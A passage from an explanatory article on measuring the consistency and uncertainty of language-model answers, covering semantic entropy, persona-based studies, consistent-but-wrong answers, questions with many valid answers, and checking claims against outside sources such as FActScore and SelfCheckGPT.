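The measure can't detect false statements either. In an answer to one persona, the model Gemma wrongly stated that workers aged 55 to 64 hold the largest share of US jobs. Its score would have gone up if its answers to all 100 personas had included the same claim. Banyas and colleagues say they didn't verify the facts.

Their example of a contradiction also shows why claims need careful matching. In Gemma's answer to one persona, older workers' participation in the labour force was rising steadily, while in its answer to another, participation had dropped during the pandemic and then recovered. Both claims could be roughly true of different periods.

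Nor can the scores separate the effect of the persona from random sampling, because the study doesn't describe any repeats with the same persona.

Failed requests probably distorted at least one result. DeepSeek-Chat-V3 scored 0.68 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, compared with 0.87 over all topics, but 13 of its 100 outputs were error messages. If an error message has a similarity of 0.1 to a real answer, and the real answers were as similar to each other as usual, those 13 outputs alone would lower the score to about 0.70. Most of the apparent inconsistency could therefore come from technical faults or refusals to answer.

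### Agreement is not truth

All of these methods measure whether answers agree, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Ma and colleagues found that in some datasets, when all the answers to a question had the same meaning, nearly half were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Their alternative uses the model's raw token scores, which are available only if the provider reveals them. On these questions, it ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones 59% to 67% of the time, which is better than guessing but still poor.

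This problem may become more important as models improve. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), larger models make far fewer errors that vary between attempts, but repeat the same wrong answer at least as often as smaller models do. Disagreement between answers would then reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

The opposite problem arises when a question has many true answers. Asked to name a city that has restricted cars, a model might correctly name ten different cities in ten attempts. The semantic entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the same as for ten invented cities. Some of the POTATO questions that McCabe and colleagues used have up to 722 correct answers.

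*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes variation that comes from an ambiguous or open question from variation that comes from a lack of knowledge. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) points out that the available scores often mix the two when several answers are valid.

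Checking the claims against an outside source can separate these cases:

| The answers | The source | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Confirms the claim | The model reliably states a true fact |
| Agree | Contradicts the claim | The model repeats an error |
| Contradict each other | Confirms one version or none | Factual drift |
| Differ without contradiction | Confirms all of them | The question has several true answers |
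| Agree or differ | Doesn't cover the claim | Unknown |

Suppose the city's traffic report gives a fall of 14.8%. Then three of the six phased-ban answers that give a figure are right. If the report gives 30%, only two are right, and a researcher who trusted the most common figure would have chosen a wrong one. The answers are the same in both cases, so the researcher can only tell which figure is right by checking the report.

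FActScore checks a long text by splitting it into small claims and comparing each with a knowledge source. *SelfCheckGPT* tests both approaches, comparing a text with either the model's other answers or a Wikipedia paragraph. Using the Wikipedia paragraph improved the versions based on entailment and on a language model's judgement, while simpler versions gained little or got worse, so the benefit of an outside source depends on the comparison method.

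Checks against outside sources can also be wrong, because a source may be out of date or define traffic differently from the answer. The model can invent citations too, so someone has to open the cited source and find the figure.

Matching the claims first saves much of this work. The 20 car-ban answers contain ten traffic figures, but all ten concern the same question, so the researcher can check them with one search of the city's report. The researcher should also look up some claims on which every answer agrees, since an error that every answer repeats can be found only by checking those claims.

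If no source covers a claim, a second model may help check it. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that different models often repeat different errors, and that using a second model's internal data improved error detection. But two models can learn the same misconception from similar training data, so a claim that both support should still count as unverified.
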